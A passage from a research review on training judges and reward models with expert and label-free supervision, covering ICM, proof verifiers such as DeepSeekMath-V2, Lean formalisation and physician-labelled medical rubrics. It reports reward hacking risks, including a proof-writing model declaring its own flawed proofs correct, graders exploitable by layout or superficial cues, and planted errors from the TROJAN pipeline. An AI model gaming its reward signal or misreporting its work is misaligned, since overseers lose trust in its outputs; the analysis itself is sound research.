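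Wen and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 models on the finished labels and compared them with models trained on other kinds of labels. The three tasks were checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two answers (Alpaca).

| Accuracy after training on | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
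| ICM's labels | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |
| Gold labels | 78.1% | 92.0% | – |
| One human label per pair | – | – | 65.5% |
| Labels from GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |

ICM also did well at guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task that people are bad at. It got about 80% right, nearly the same as with gold labels, while five human annotators got 60%.

In the most ambitious test, the researchers trained a full assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They used a faster version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on them, and ran reinforcement learning against it. They trained a second assistant the same way with production-grade human labels, then scored both with Anthropic's reward model for Claude 4 Opus. Their average scores were level. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding, where Wen and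 colleagues suspect the human labels were of higher quality.

The accuracy of the reward models supports the same conclusion. With 5,000 pairs, the Sonnet reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average than the label-free one. On two difficult parts of RewardBench, one of them in mathematics, most of the reward models tested scored close to chance, but the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels got 66% right. With only 512 human labels to train on, the label-free model was more accurate than the human-labeled one. A few hundred labels seem to add little to what a strong model can learn without them, but several thousand good ones can improve its accuracy on the hard problems where expertise ought to matter.

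### How far this applies to expertise

The benchmarks in the table don't test expertise. GSM8K is grade-school maths that any careful adult can check. The gold labels for Alpaca are majority votes of four human raters, and the human labels that ICM beat came from one rater per pair. ICM's labels therefore trained a model to predict a panel of similar people better than a single rater's labels did. If the panel shares a mistake, the gold label contains it, and a judge that avoids the mistake is marked wrong.

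Wen and colleagues also found that ICM fails when the quality being judged is not "salient" to the model. They invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in what the model had learned about good poems favours mentioning the sun. Correct arithmetic is salient, and much of medicine probably is too. A particular hospital's rules on when to refer a patient are probably not, so somebody who knows them would have to write them down.

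In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues investigated why ICM works. Showing a model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. A basic loop, in which the model's predictions become the examples for the next round and a rule removes contradictions, closed 83% to 100%. Much of the gain comes from making the task clear, so matching gold labels on these benchmarks is evidently not very hard.

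When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the number of training examples from about 2,000 to about 30,000, training on gold labels improved results by roughly 10 percentage points. Their label-free methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to near chance. They attribute the difference to a large set of correct labels teaching a model new things as well as drawing out what it already knows. They did not run ICM at this size, but the result is a serious problem for the claim that elicitation is enough.

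They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had finished 256 examples, and other researchers told them of similar problems. A developer without gold labels would have had no way to know when to stop. The TruthfulQA score has a further flaw, because the consistency rule grouped answers to each question by whether they were actually true. If the question was which is the biggest European city that isn't a seat of national government, a model that could rule out London would also label Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg correctly without having to judge them separately.

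*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of where the supervision in such methods comes from. It proves that maximising coherence amounts to choosing the labels with the shortest description, where the pretrained model determines what counts as short. On this account, the methods are only partly unsupervised, because the guidance comes from pretraining. Experts wrote much of the pretraining text, so label-free training can draw on what they published, but not on knowledge they never wrote down.

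### Three harder conditions

Standard benchmarks also have conveniences that real work lacks. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed three of them, one at a time. They tested prompting methods, including the loop described above, and probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations.

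The first test added a distraction more salient than the truth. Each item was a school maths problem with one right and one wrong solution, and a new line in the prompt reported that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. For most methods, unusual punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, so the damage depended on how salient the distraction was to the model. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct. Almost every method sorted the statements more by whether they were left-wing or right-wing than by whether they were true. In expert fields, the equivalent might be a treatment that is still widely recommended even though recent trials have discredited it.

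The next experiment used lopsided training data, like the data a good model would produce if nearly all its answers were correct. The task was to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, and the score was the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one (0.5 is guessing). When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only one method scored above 0.75. This was an easy-to-hard probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and it scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model. The higher score supports the idea that the larger model has a general representation of truth that a probe can find, although 0.87 still means ranking about one pair in eight wrongly.

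The last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good judge would give the opinions middling scores and reserve extreme scores for the maths. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the total variation in scores came from the maths. This share would be 50% if a method treated the two alike and close to 100% for an ideal judge. Every method without gold labels stayed below 60%, even though some were good at telling right maths from wrong. The evidence on many medical questions is unsettled, and a reward model that scored answers to them confidently would teach a language model to sound certain about them.

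Combining easy labels with label-free training helped in some of these tests, and so did pooling many probes, but neither helped reliably. The study did not cover fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, and its models were small by current standards, so better results may well be possible. The most troubling point is that these failures would go unnoticed, because people would use such methods where nobody can check the answers, and a judge that had learned to follow the professor would appear to work.

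### A fair test on expert outputs

None of these experiments compared judges trained on easy problems, lay labels, expert labels and no labels, using outputs that take an expert to grade. A fair test would use proofs or diagnoses that a strong model wrote after the judge's training data ends. Several experts would grade each one independently, and non-experts would grade the same set. Researchers would then train copies of one model under each of the four conditions. They would need to try several quantities of expert labels, up to the tens of thousands if they could afford it, because gold labels outperformed label-free methods only in the larger experiments.

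The most important outputs to test are those that experts agree on and most non-experts misjudge. With 400 of them, the margin of error on a judge's accuracy would be about plus or minus five percentage points. If one output in five is of this kind, experts would have to grade 2,000 outputs to find 400, which means 6,000 judgements with three experts per output. This is expensive for a test, but far cheaper than labelling a full training set.

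The test set should keep the natural mix of right and wrong answers and include some questions that experts consider unsettled. Researchers should not use gold labels to decide when to stop training or which method to keep, and this also applies to proof verifiers that label their own training data. Researchers should also train a language model against each judge and have experts grade what it writes, because Burns and colleagues skipped that step and Wen and colleagues used another reward model to do the grading.

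If a label-free judge did as well as the expert-trained one on the contested outputs, both before and after that training, developers would need experts only to run tests like this one. If it did as well as a judge trained on 500 expert labels but worse than one trained on 30,000, they would need experts for training too, and the cost would depend on how much each expert label could improve the judge.

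## Mathematical proofs: graders trained on mathematicians' scores

Developers have gone further in training judges on expert labels in mathematics than in any other field. Mathematics suits this kind of training because mathematicians usually agree on whether a proof is valid, while most other people may be unable to tell a flawed proof from a sound one.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

Language models sometimes reach correct answers by invalid reasoning, like a pupil who simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes, a method that fails on almost every other fraction. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) collected 32 questions for which all of one model's correct answers had come from invalid reasoning, then gave them to stronger models. GPT-5 used flawed reasoning in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini in 12 of its 25. A reward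 that checks only the final answer would have given all 16 of these solutions full marks. The researchers picked questions likely to provoke flawed reasoning, so the usual rate is probably lower.

Many problems have no final answer to check. The first problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asks for a proof that, for any positive integers k and d, every digit of n^k in base 2n is greater than d when n is odd and large enough. The question already states the conclusion, so sound and unsound attempts end with the same line. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin et al., 2025) lists common faults in models' solutions, such as assuming the thing to be proved, checking only a few small cases, or citing a plausible theorem that doesn't exist.

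### What untrained judges miss

A strong general model with no special training would be the cheapest grader. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts with PhD-level training grade 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems, then asked leading models whether each proof was valid.

| Judge | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
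| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 26.7% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% |

These proofs were harder to judge than most, because the researchers kept plausible ones that a smaller model judged inconsistently across repeated attempts. The judges also rejected many bad proofs for the wrong reason. When a rejection counted only if its explanation matched the experts', GPT-5.5's success rate on invalid proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1%.

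Accepting invalid proofs does the most damage on hard problems, where valid ones are rare. If only 10 of 100 proofs were valid, GPT-5.5 would approve about 8 valid proofs and 24 invalid ones at the rates in the table, so three-quarters of the proofs it approved would be wrong. In an extreme case, Mahdavi and colleagues had the older GPT-5 grade 48 attempts at two difficult olympiad problems. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 passed seven, so it was right 85% of the time even though every proof it approved was wrong. Neither adding a correct solution to the prompt nor taking a majority vote over five verdicts fixed this.

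Some of the AI judges' errors resemble those of a trusting layperson. In one case from *QEDBENCH* (2026), the algebra statement to be proved was false, and the "proofs" relied on invented algebraic facts. Human graders gave them 0, while nearly every leading AI judge gave them 0.9 or 1.0.

More recent models probably do better. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 on IMO-GradingBench, a set of human-graded solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Its accuracy on valid proofs and its accuracy on invalid proofs averaged 85.4%. These proofs were different from the ones used for the table, so we can't tell from this result how much of the gap in the table has closed.

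General reward models have had a less direct test. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, had four AI graders mark 48 olympiad solutions 16 times each, then used ready-made reward models to pick one of the 16 markings. Averaged over the four graders, the markings picked by two general reward models agreed with experts no better than a single marking with no selection (weighted kappas of 0.38 and 0.36, against 0.39). Two reward models built for mathematics did no better.

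Models that are good at solving problems aren't necessarily good at judging proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a small model to solve 19,200 problems with known answers, and its accuracy at labelling the steps of a proof barely changed (48.2% before, 48.3% after). In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), a test built from pairs of proofs written in computer code, general ability as a judge carried over better than specialised training did. Kong and colleagues found that models that wrote better proofs also caught more invalid ones, but GPT-5.5, the best writer, rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly all for minor issues such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation. A good grader apparently needs to be trained on proofs that somebody has already graded.

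### DeepSeekMath-V2

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a system of this kind in November 2025. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, favouring olympiads and recent problems that ask for a proof. One of DeepSeek's models wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, because its first drafts tended to be short and full of errors. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample:

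- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or missing details
- 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap

The verifier, a language model, reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives its own score, s′. If the experts' score is s, it earns:

score reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

A verifier gets a reward of 1 if its score for a proof matches the experts' score, and 0.5 if it gives 0.5 to a proof the experts scored 0. This reward is multiplied by a format reward, which is 1 if the report follows the required layout and 0 otherwise.

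This formula has a loophole because it uses only the score. Suppose the experts gave a proof 0 because line 7 divides by a quantity that could be zero. A verifier that also gives 0 but wrongly faults line 3 receives the full reward of 1, while one that finds the fault in line 7 but treats it as minor, and so gives 0.5, receives only half as much.

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second set of expert judgements. This time the experts scored the verifier's analyses, asking whether the faults were real and whether they justified the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these quality scores, which also run from 0 to 1. The reward then became:

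reward = format reward × score reward × analysis quality

In the example, the analysis that blames line 3 now earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. If the lenient analysis of line 7 gets a quality score of 0.5, because the fault is real but the proof's score is too generous, it earns 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An analysis that identifies line 7 and gives the proof a score of 0 earns 1.

The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the meta-verifier produced these quality figures, and the verifier had been trained to satisfy it, so over-optimisation may explain part of the rise. Kong and colleagues tried a similar reward and checked the results against expert verdicts. Rewarding a verifier for its reasons as well as its verdict raised the share of invalid proofs it caught from 67.3% to 72.1%, and barely changed the share of valid proofs it accepted. The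 test used only 94 proofs, so the improvement could be luck, but it is weak evidence that experts' reasons can help, even though the general annotators' reasons in HelpSteer2 did not.

The verifier then served as the reward model for a proof-writing model. Left to itself, this model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. DeepSeek therefore made it assess each proof after writing it, and weighted the two parts of the reward:

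reward = format reward × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment reward)

As before, the self-assessment reward is the score reward multiplied by the analysis quality. A worthless proof can receive up to 0.24 if the self-assessment accurately describes its faults, but receives nothing if the self-assessment calls it perfect.

### Labelling without people

As the writer improved, its mistakes became subtler and the experts needed longer to find them. DeepSeek first helped them by supplying several of the verifier's analyses with each proof, since confirming a suspected error is easier than hunting for one. It then automated the whole procedure:

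1. The verifier writes many independent analyses of a proof.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks it several times. A majority must confirm the fault for the analysis to count.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1.
5. Any other proof goes to an expert or is thrown away.

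In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human annotation entirely. It works because one good analysis is enough to expose a flaw. If each analysis had an independent 10% chance of exposing it, at least one of 8 analyses would do so 57% of the time, and at least one of 64 would do so 99.9% of the time. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of rule with majority voting on olympiad proofs. Adding more votes barely improved a model's verdicts, but rejecting a proof if any check found an error kept improving them as the number of checks grew.

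The method fails when a proof contains an error that the verifier can't recognise. Every analysis misses the error, the proof gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to approve similar proofs. Shao and colleagues say quality checks showed good agreement between the automatic labels and experts, but they give no agreement rate.

### Who graded the results

For the hardest contests, DeepSeekMath-V2 started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

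| Problems | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 solved (83.3% of points) | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, part credit on another (73.8%) | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, a US undergraduate contest | 11 of 12 solved, 118 points of 120 | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google's DeepThink on the easier half, competitive on the harder half | Experts |
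| 91 in-house problems | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its own verifier |
| 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist | Scores rose with repeated revision | Its own verifier |

The last two rows are weak evidence because DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained to score well with this verifier and the other models were not. The expert-graded results are much more convincing. The best human score in that year's Putnam was 90, and both olympiad results were at gold-medal level. The expert-graded results also show that the verifier's scores remained useful while another model was trained to raise them.

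The paper does not report how many experts took part, how much time they spent, how many proofs or analyses they scored, or how often they agreed with one another.

### What a few thousand labels can buy

Kong and colleagues trained a verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations, starting from an open model with 35 billion parameters. They tested it on 94 proofs held out from training.

| Judge | Invalid proofs caught | Valid proofs accepted |
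|---|---|---|
| The open model before training | 51.6% | 76.1% |
| The trained verifier, one check | 77.0% | 81.4% |
| The trained verifier, eight checks that must all approve | 85.0% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 80.0% | 63.2% |

A couple of thousand labels were therefore enough to lift a modest model above one of the best general models of mid-2026. Some of the gain may come from familiarity, since the training data included other proofs of problems in the benchmark. The researchers had sent experts the most doubtful proofs, and most turned out to be wrong. Training on these made the verifier too quick to reject, and at one stage it accepted only 56.8% of valid proofs. The researchers fixed this by having models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, which added about 1,200 correct examples.

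Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, tried to use far less human work. Three AI models gave a total of five verdicts on each proof, and Yang and colleagues kept only proofs with five matching verdicts. They divided the proofs into batches by source, by the model that wrote them and by the prompting method. People checked a sample of each batch and discarded the whole batch if too many labels were wrong. Twelve of 30 batches failed, which shows that AI judges can often agree and still be unreliable. In the batches that passed, an average of 94.3% of the labels matched the human verdict. The final set had 20,904 examples, including added reference solutions and deliberately empty proofs. The audit took under 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more for labelling everything by hand.

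The largest of the resulting verifiers judged 82.4% of human-labelled proofs correctly, up from 72.5% before training. Two of the models that had labelled its training data scored about 75% on the same test. The smallest verifier, the only one with a published breakdown, still approved roughly 43% of the invalid proofs. The requirement for unanimous labels may partly explain this, because it removes the proofs that models disagree about, which are probably the hardest, and leaves in any errors that all the models share.

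Yang and colleagues also compared their smallest verifier with one trained from the same starting model on about 3,000 fully human-labelled proofs from the Open Proof Corpus. Each verifier did better on the test from its own collection. Yang and colleagues' verifier scored 76.8% against the other's 64.6% on their own test, and 75.7% against 82.0% on the Open Proof Corpus test. Neither approach is clearly better, and a verifier's score seems to depend heavily on how closely the test resembles its training data.

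Mahdavi and colleagues found that some of that resemblance can be reproduced without checking any mathematics. Their rule for the Open Proof Corpus labels a proof wrong if the problem mentions a triangle. Otherwise, it labels the proof right if the text contains three hyphens in a row and wrong if it doesn't. The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because models are bad at geometry and the models that wrote the best proofs happened to separate their sections with hyphens.

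They then trained a model on the corpus and tested it on a harder set of proofs. Training raised the share of valid proofs among those the model approved from 22.9% to 54.0%. On problems with a known final answer, however, the share of approved solutions with the right answer rose only from 60.4% to 62.6%. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to notice signs of a poor proof, such as missing justifications, without getting better at following the mathematics. Lay raters' choices have the same ambiguity, but here it arose even though the labels were mostly correct. Expert labels evidently need to be paired with proofs whose validity can't be guessed from superficial features. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a study of proof quality, abandoned several small judges, including one trained on this corpus, because they were either too inaccurate or biased towards certain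 models' proofs.

### Marking schemes in place of training

Experts can also help a grader without training it. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, used experts to build a test, ProofBench, and then looked for the best way to instruct an existing model to grade proofs. ProofBench has 145 problems from six competitions and 435 solutions by three AI models. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem from the reference solutions, and the experts judged about 85% of the schemes to be good. One scheme awards 2 points for a step that uses the pigeonhole principle and allows at most 5 of 7 points if the proof of a key lemma is flawed.

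Five experts with experience of the Putnam or national olympiads marked the solutions from 0 to 7. When two of them marked the same solution, their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

The best automatic grader, ProofGrader, gives OpenAI's o3 model the reference solution and the marking scheme, has it mark the proof five times and takes the median. Its marks differed from the experts' by 0.926 points on average, compared with 1.68 for a single marking by o3 with neither document. That single marking especially overmarked bad proofs, giving those that deserved 0 to 2 points about 1.7 too many. Most of the improvement came from the marking scheme.

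Ma and colleagues then tested whether ProofGrader could pick the best of another model's proofs. They had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, used different graders to choose the best proof for each problem, and compared the experts' marks for the chosen proofs. ProofGrader's choices averaged 4.14 out of 7. Choices by a naive grader that only labelled proofs "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48, and human selection would have reached 4.62. ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the naive grader and human selection.

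That result is less useful to anyone who needs a valid proof. Only 14 of the 29 problems had even one proof that earned 6 points or more, so much of the difference came from choosing better failed proofs. When Mahdavi and colleagues repeated the selection test with other models, the seven-point scale had no consistent advantage in finding correct proofs, and reference solutions and marking schemes didn't help. Partial credit could still be valuable in training, since a model can learn from it which of two failed attempts came closer.

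Choosing among 16 proofs also puts much less pressure on a grader than reinforcement learning does, and a model in training could exploit ProofGrader's weaknesses. It sometimes overrated solutions that followed the layout of the marking scheme or used advanced techniques, even when the central claim was false. It was also less accurate when given a marking scheme other than the one the experts had used. A research problem has no reference solution, so somebody would have to solve it before this kind of grader could work as intended.

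### Proofs with planted errors

Finding a subtle error in a proof takes an expert a long time, but inserting one is fairly quick. Ospanov and colleagues took correct solutions to the six problems of USAMO 2025 and planted errors that should lose a chosen number of points, such as a lemma applied without justification. Two experts then marked the 48 resulting proofs and agreed well, with a weighted kappa of 0.76. No AI model reached 0.70 even when given the reference solution and marking scheme, and the best reached only 0.53 without them. These figures are rough because there were only six problems, but the proofs are close to the case that matters most here, an argument that is correct and well written except for a deliberate error.

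The same study automated the sabotage with a pipeline called TROJAN, in which Claude Opus 4.6 inserts errors into a proof to match a target mark, criticises the result and revises it. Experts who checked 50 of these proofs agreed closely with the intended marks (a weighted kappa of 0.78), so experts would only need to audit a sample. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on the output raised its agreement with the intended marks from 0.36 to 0.47 when it had the reference solution and marking scheme. Without them, agreement rose from −0.11 to 0.06, which is still close to chance. The test used other proofs from the same pipeline, so it is unclear whether the training helps with the mistakes models make in genuine attempts at a proof.

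Experts also miss errors. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 cases in which GPT-5 had rejected an olympiad proof that human annotators had passed. GPT-5 had found a critical error that the annotators missed in nine cases and a minor error in another nine, while its objections in the other two were nonsense. Of 20 objections from a small open model, 18 were nonsense. The published figures therefore probably exaggerate how often strong judges reject valid proofs. Experts may now be more useful checking a strong model's objections than marking every proof from scratch, a division of labour similar to DeepSeek's.

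### Checking proofs in Lean

Proofs can be checked without judging prose if they are written in Lean, a proof assistant and programming language. The author writes each step as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that it follows from the axioms and from results already proved. A persuasive tone has no effect on the check, and a false statement like the one in QEDBENCH would have no proof.

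Until recently the objection was that translating a proof into Lean took experts far too long. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), by the company Axiom Math, shows how quickly that has changed. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages by roughly 100 mathematicians. In October 2026, Axiom Math published a complete Lean version of 43.1 million lines, which dozens of AI agents had produced in 24 days under the direction of the company's engineers and mathematicians. Nobody has to read all those lines to check the proof, because Lean's kernel has checked every step. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, explains that the project also found a problem in a published argument for one of the component theorems, and that the formal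 proof uses a different argument.

Lean can also supply labels for training graders of proofs written in ordinary prose. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had a model write each step of a proof twice, once in words and once in Lean, without seeing whether the code worked. They then labelled the worded step according to whether Lean accepted the code. This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps, without human annotation. A small verifier trained on them scored 66.4% on IMO-GradingBench, while the same model trained on PRM800K, a large set of human labels for steps in shorter solutions, scored 57.0%. The verifier trained on human labels did better on one of the other four tests.

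The labels are noisy, because code can fail even when the mathematics is correct. Another model screened for such cases, but many remained. An AI auditor checked 30 steps labeled wrong from each of the two most common error types and judged 13 of the 30 sound in each group. The trained verifier also scored far below Claude Fable 5.1's 85.4%. Lean labels still look like a cheap way to improve a small judge, and more can be added as models learn to prove harder theorems.

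Once a formal proof is finished, experts only need to check that its statement means what the author intended. The classification sorts the finite simple groups into three broad kinds, called cyclic, alternating and Lie type, plus 26 exceptions, and each of these terms must be defined in code. If the definition of "Lie type" included too many groups, the theorem would be easier to prove and would no longer be the classification, but the kernel would still accept the proof. It would also accept a theorem about objects that satisfy two contradictory conditions, since anything is true of objects that don't exist. Checking the definitions takes far less work than refereeing 15,000 pages, but it still requires someone who knows group theory.

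Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, discusses how far to trust such claims. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which included some Lean code. It has since retracted three, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error that a complete formal proof would have exposed. The post argues that Lean code is an important signal, but that readers need to run certain tests before trusting it if an AI wrote it, and that nobody had yet done so systematically for OpenAI's collection. Lean's kernel has also had a bug that affected its soundness, the guarantee that it accepts only valid proofs.

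Lean also can't show whether a result is worth having, because its kernel accepts any valid proof, even of a pointless theorem. Nor does a reader learn much about why the classification is true from 43.1 million lines of code. With hundreds of papers arriving at once, mathematicians still have to decide which ones to read, which ideas to build on and which of two valid proofs explains more. A reward model could learn to predict those choices only from comparisons made by mathematicians, who probably agree much less about which theorems matter than about which proofs are valid.

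## Medical answers: what physicians prefer and what users prefer

Medical answers mix judgements of fact with judgements of what matters. Whether a drug is safe to take with a blood thinner has a right answer, but how strongly to urge a frightened patient to go to hospital depends partly on the rater's priorities. Physicians can disagree with lay raters, and with one another, about both kinds of judgement.

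### Physicians relabel users' choices

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often physicians disagree with users and with each other about the same answers. They started with 103,575 prompts, each with a pair of answers, from Chatbot Arena and HelpSteer3-Preference, a successor to the HelpSteer2 dataset. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to select the 7,034 that called for medical knowledge. Each pair already had a preference label, usually from ordinary users. Three physicians from a group of 111 then judged each pair afresh. The physicians came from many specialties, most often surgery and internal medicine.

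All three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest. (Three people tossing coins would be unanimous 25% of the time.) When three physicians split two to one, only one of the three possible pairings agrees, so the chance that two randomly chosen physicians prefer the same answer is:

0.552 + 0.448 × 1/3 = 0.70

Physicians agreed with the users' labels on 60% to 64% of pairs and with one another on 70%, a gap of 6 to 10 percentage points. The gap looks larger when compared with the 50% agreement expected by chance. Physicians agreed with one another 20 points more often than that, but with users only 10 to 14 points more often.

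This arithmetic assumes that physicians had to choose one of the two answers. Lyu and colleagues never mention ties, but their overall kappa of 0.47 suggests that physicians could declare them, unless the published figures are inconsistent. With 70% raw agreement, that kappa implies 44% agreement by chance. If raters had only two options and picked each at rates similar to each other's, chance agreement couldn't be below 50%, and kappa would be at most 0.40. Chatbot Arena lets its users declare ties. If those tie votes stayed in the data and physicians had to pick a side, physicians could never match them, and the gap between physicians and users would be partly an artefact.

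The most damaging pairs for a reward model are those where the user chose an answer that all three physicians rejected. Lyu and colleagues don't count these pairs, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If users did no better than chance on the 44.8% of pairs that divided the physicians, those pairs would contribute 0.448 × 0.5 = 0.224 to the match rate. To reach about 0.62 overall, users would have to agree with the physicians on (0.62 − 0.224) / 0.552 = 72% of the unanimous pairs. They would have preferred the answer that every physician rejected on the other 28%, or about 1,100 pairs.

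Not all of these would be mistakes, because some users are clinicians and a user knows better than a physician whether an answer addressed what they meant to ask. Still, a reward model trained on the users' votes would learn to favour the rejected answer in many of these cases.

### From labels to rubrics and principles

Lyu and colleagues used the physicians' choices to write rubrics, in four steps:

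1. GPT-5.1 read the question, both answers and the physicians' majority choice, and drafted 7 to 20 checkable criteria.
2. A physician flagged wrong or vague criteria and suggested missing ones.
3. A second physician checked the revised list.
4. If the two disagreed, the list went through another round.

About 75% of the lists passed in the first round, and none needed more than three.

Each list applied to a single question, so the researchers looked for patterns that would apply to other questions. Working with physicians, they sorted questions by urgency, whether the missing information could be obtained in conversation, whether the user was a professional, and which of 21 types of task was involved. GPT-5.1 proposed most of the task types. The physicians added guidance before and after surgery and other procedures, which patients often asked about but GPT-5.1's groupings had underrepresented.

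Software then grouped similar criteria within each category, GPT-5.1 summarised each group in a sentence, and physicians edited the results into 119 principles. One principle is that when a serious question can't be settled without examining the patient, the model should state the limits of remote advice, avoid a definite diagnosis and suggest a low-risk way to find out more. For a new question, GPT-5.1 chooses the categories, looks up the matching principles (about 23 on average) and turns them into a rubric. Lyu and colleagues produced rubrics for another 16,872 questions this way, without a physician writing any of them.

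They used the rubrics to train Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, with another model grading its answers. The table gives scores on OpenAI's HealthBench, on its hardest questions, and on two parts of LLMEval-Med, a test built from health records and expert-written cases.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench overall | Medical reasoning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
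| None | 5.2% | 40.6% | 39.2% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2% | 46.9% | 39.2% | 85.3% |
| Drafts edited by physicians | 22.9% | 51.0% | 46.1% | 81.7% |
| Written from the principles, same questions | 24.4% | 51.1% | 42.2% | 80.7% |
| Written from the principles, 16,872 more questions | 27.2% | 52.9% | 44.7% | 87.2% |

The physician-edited rubrics raised the HealthBench Hard score from 5.2% to 22.9%, but GPT-5.1's unedited drafts raised it to 21.2%. The edits added more to the overall HealthBench score (4.1 points) and the reasoning score (6.9 points), but the safety score was 3.6 points lower with them. The paper gives no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be noise. Rubrics written from the principles did about as well on HealthBench as rubrics that physicians had edited one by one, so developers may not need to pay a physician to edit the rubric for every question.

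The drafts also drew on physicians' judgement, because GPT-5.1 had seen which answer the majority preferred. Lyu and colleagues didn't do another run with rubrics drafted from the users' choices, so we can't tell how much the relabelling helped or whether lay labels would have been good enough.

HealthBench scores may also overstate the benefits of this kind of training, because the benchmark grades answers against rubrics, and a model trained on rubrics can learn to meet common criteria, such as including warning signs and advice on when to seek care. Lyu and colleagues conclude that their method mainly improves helpfulness and safety, with little consistent effect on reasoning.

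### Five minutes or thirty

The physicians worked 632.2 hours at $24 an hour, for a total of $15,172.80. Each comparison took an average of 5.4 minutes and cost $2.16, which is cheap for expert labels.

The work was also very fast. Each comparison needed three labels and an average of 1.34 rounds of review by two physicians, or about 5.7 tasks. If the 632 hours cover all of these tasks, each took 57 seconds on average. If they cover only the work on rubrics, each review took about two minutes. Either way, that is little time to read two chatbot answers or check up to 20 criteria, and haste may explain some of the split votes.

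In *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians, each with at least five years in practice, spent far longer on each comparison, about 30 minutes, and were paid $4 for it. At that pace, labelling the ClinAlign pairs would have taken about 3,500 hours and cost $84,000 at ClinAlign's hourly rate. The *ProMedical* physicians also had more to do, since they checked both answers against every criterion in a detailed rubric. They worked independently, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. Their weighted kappa was 0.88, far above ClinAlign's 0.47. The extra time and the detailed criteria could each have contributed to the difference. Neither study tested whether spending more time on each label produces a better reward model.

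The slow work went into a test set of 795 questions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rubrics for the training set of about 50,000 questions, and physicians corrected batches of 500, which then served as examples for the next round. In one case, a user asked about an aunt's liver cancer and wrote "If you are a doctor, please answer." Under the draft rubric, an answer failed for disclosing that it came from an AI. The physicians rewrote the rubric so that disclosing this counted as safe and a separate criterion rewarded a professional tone.

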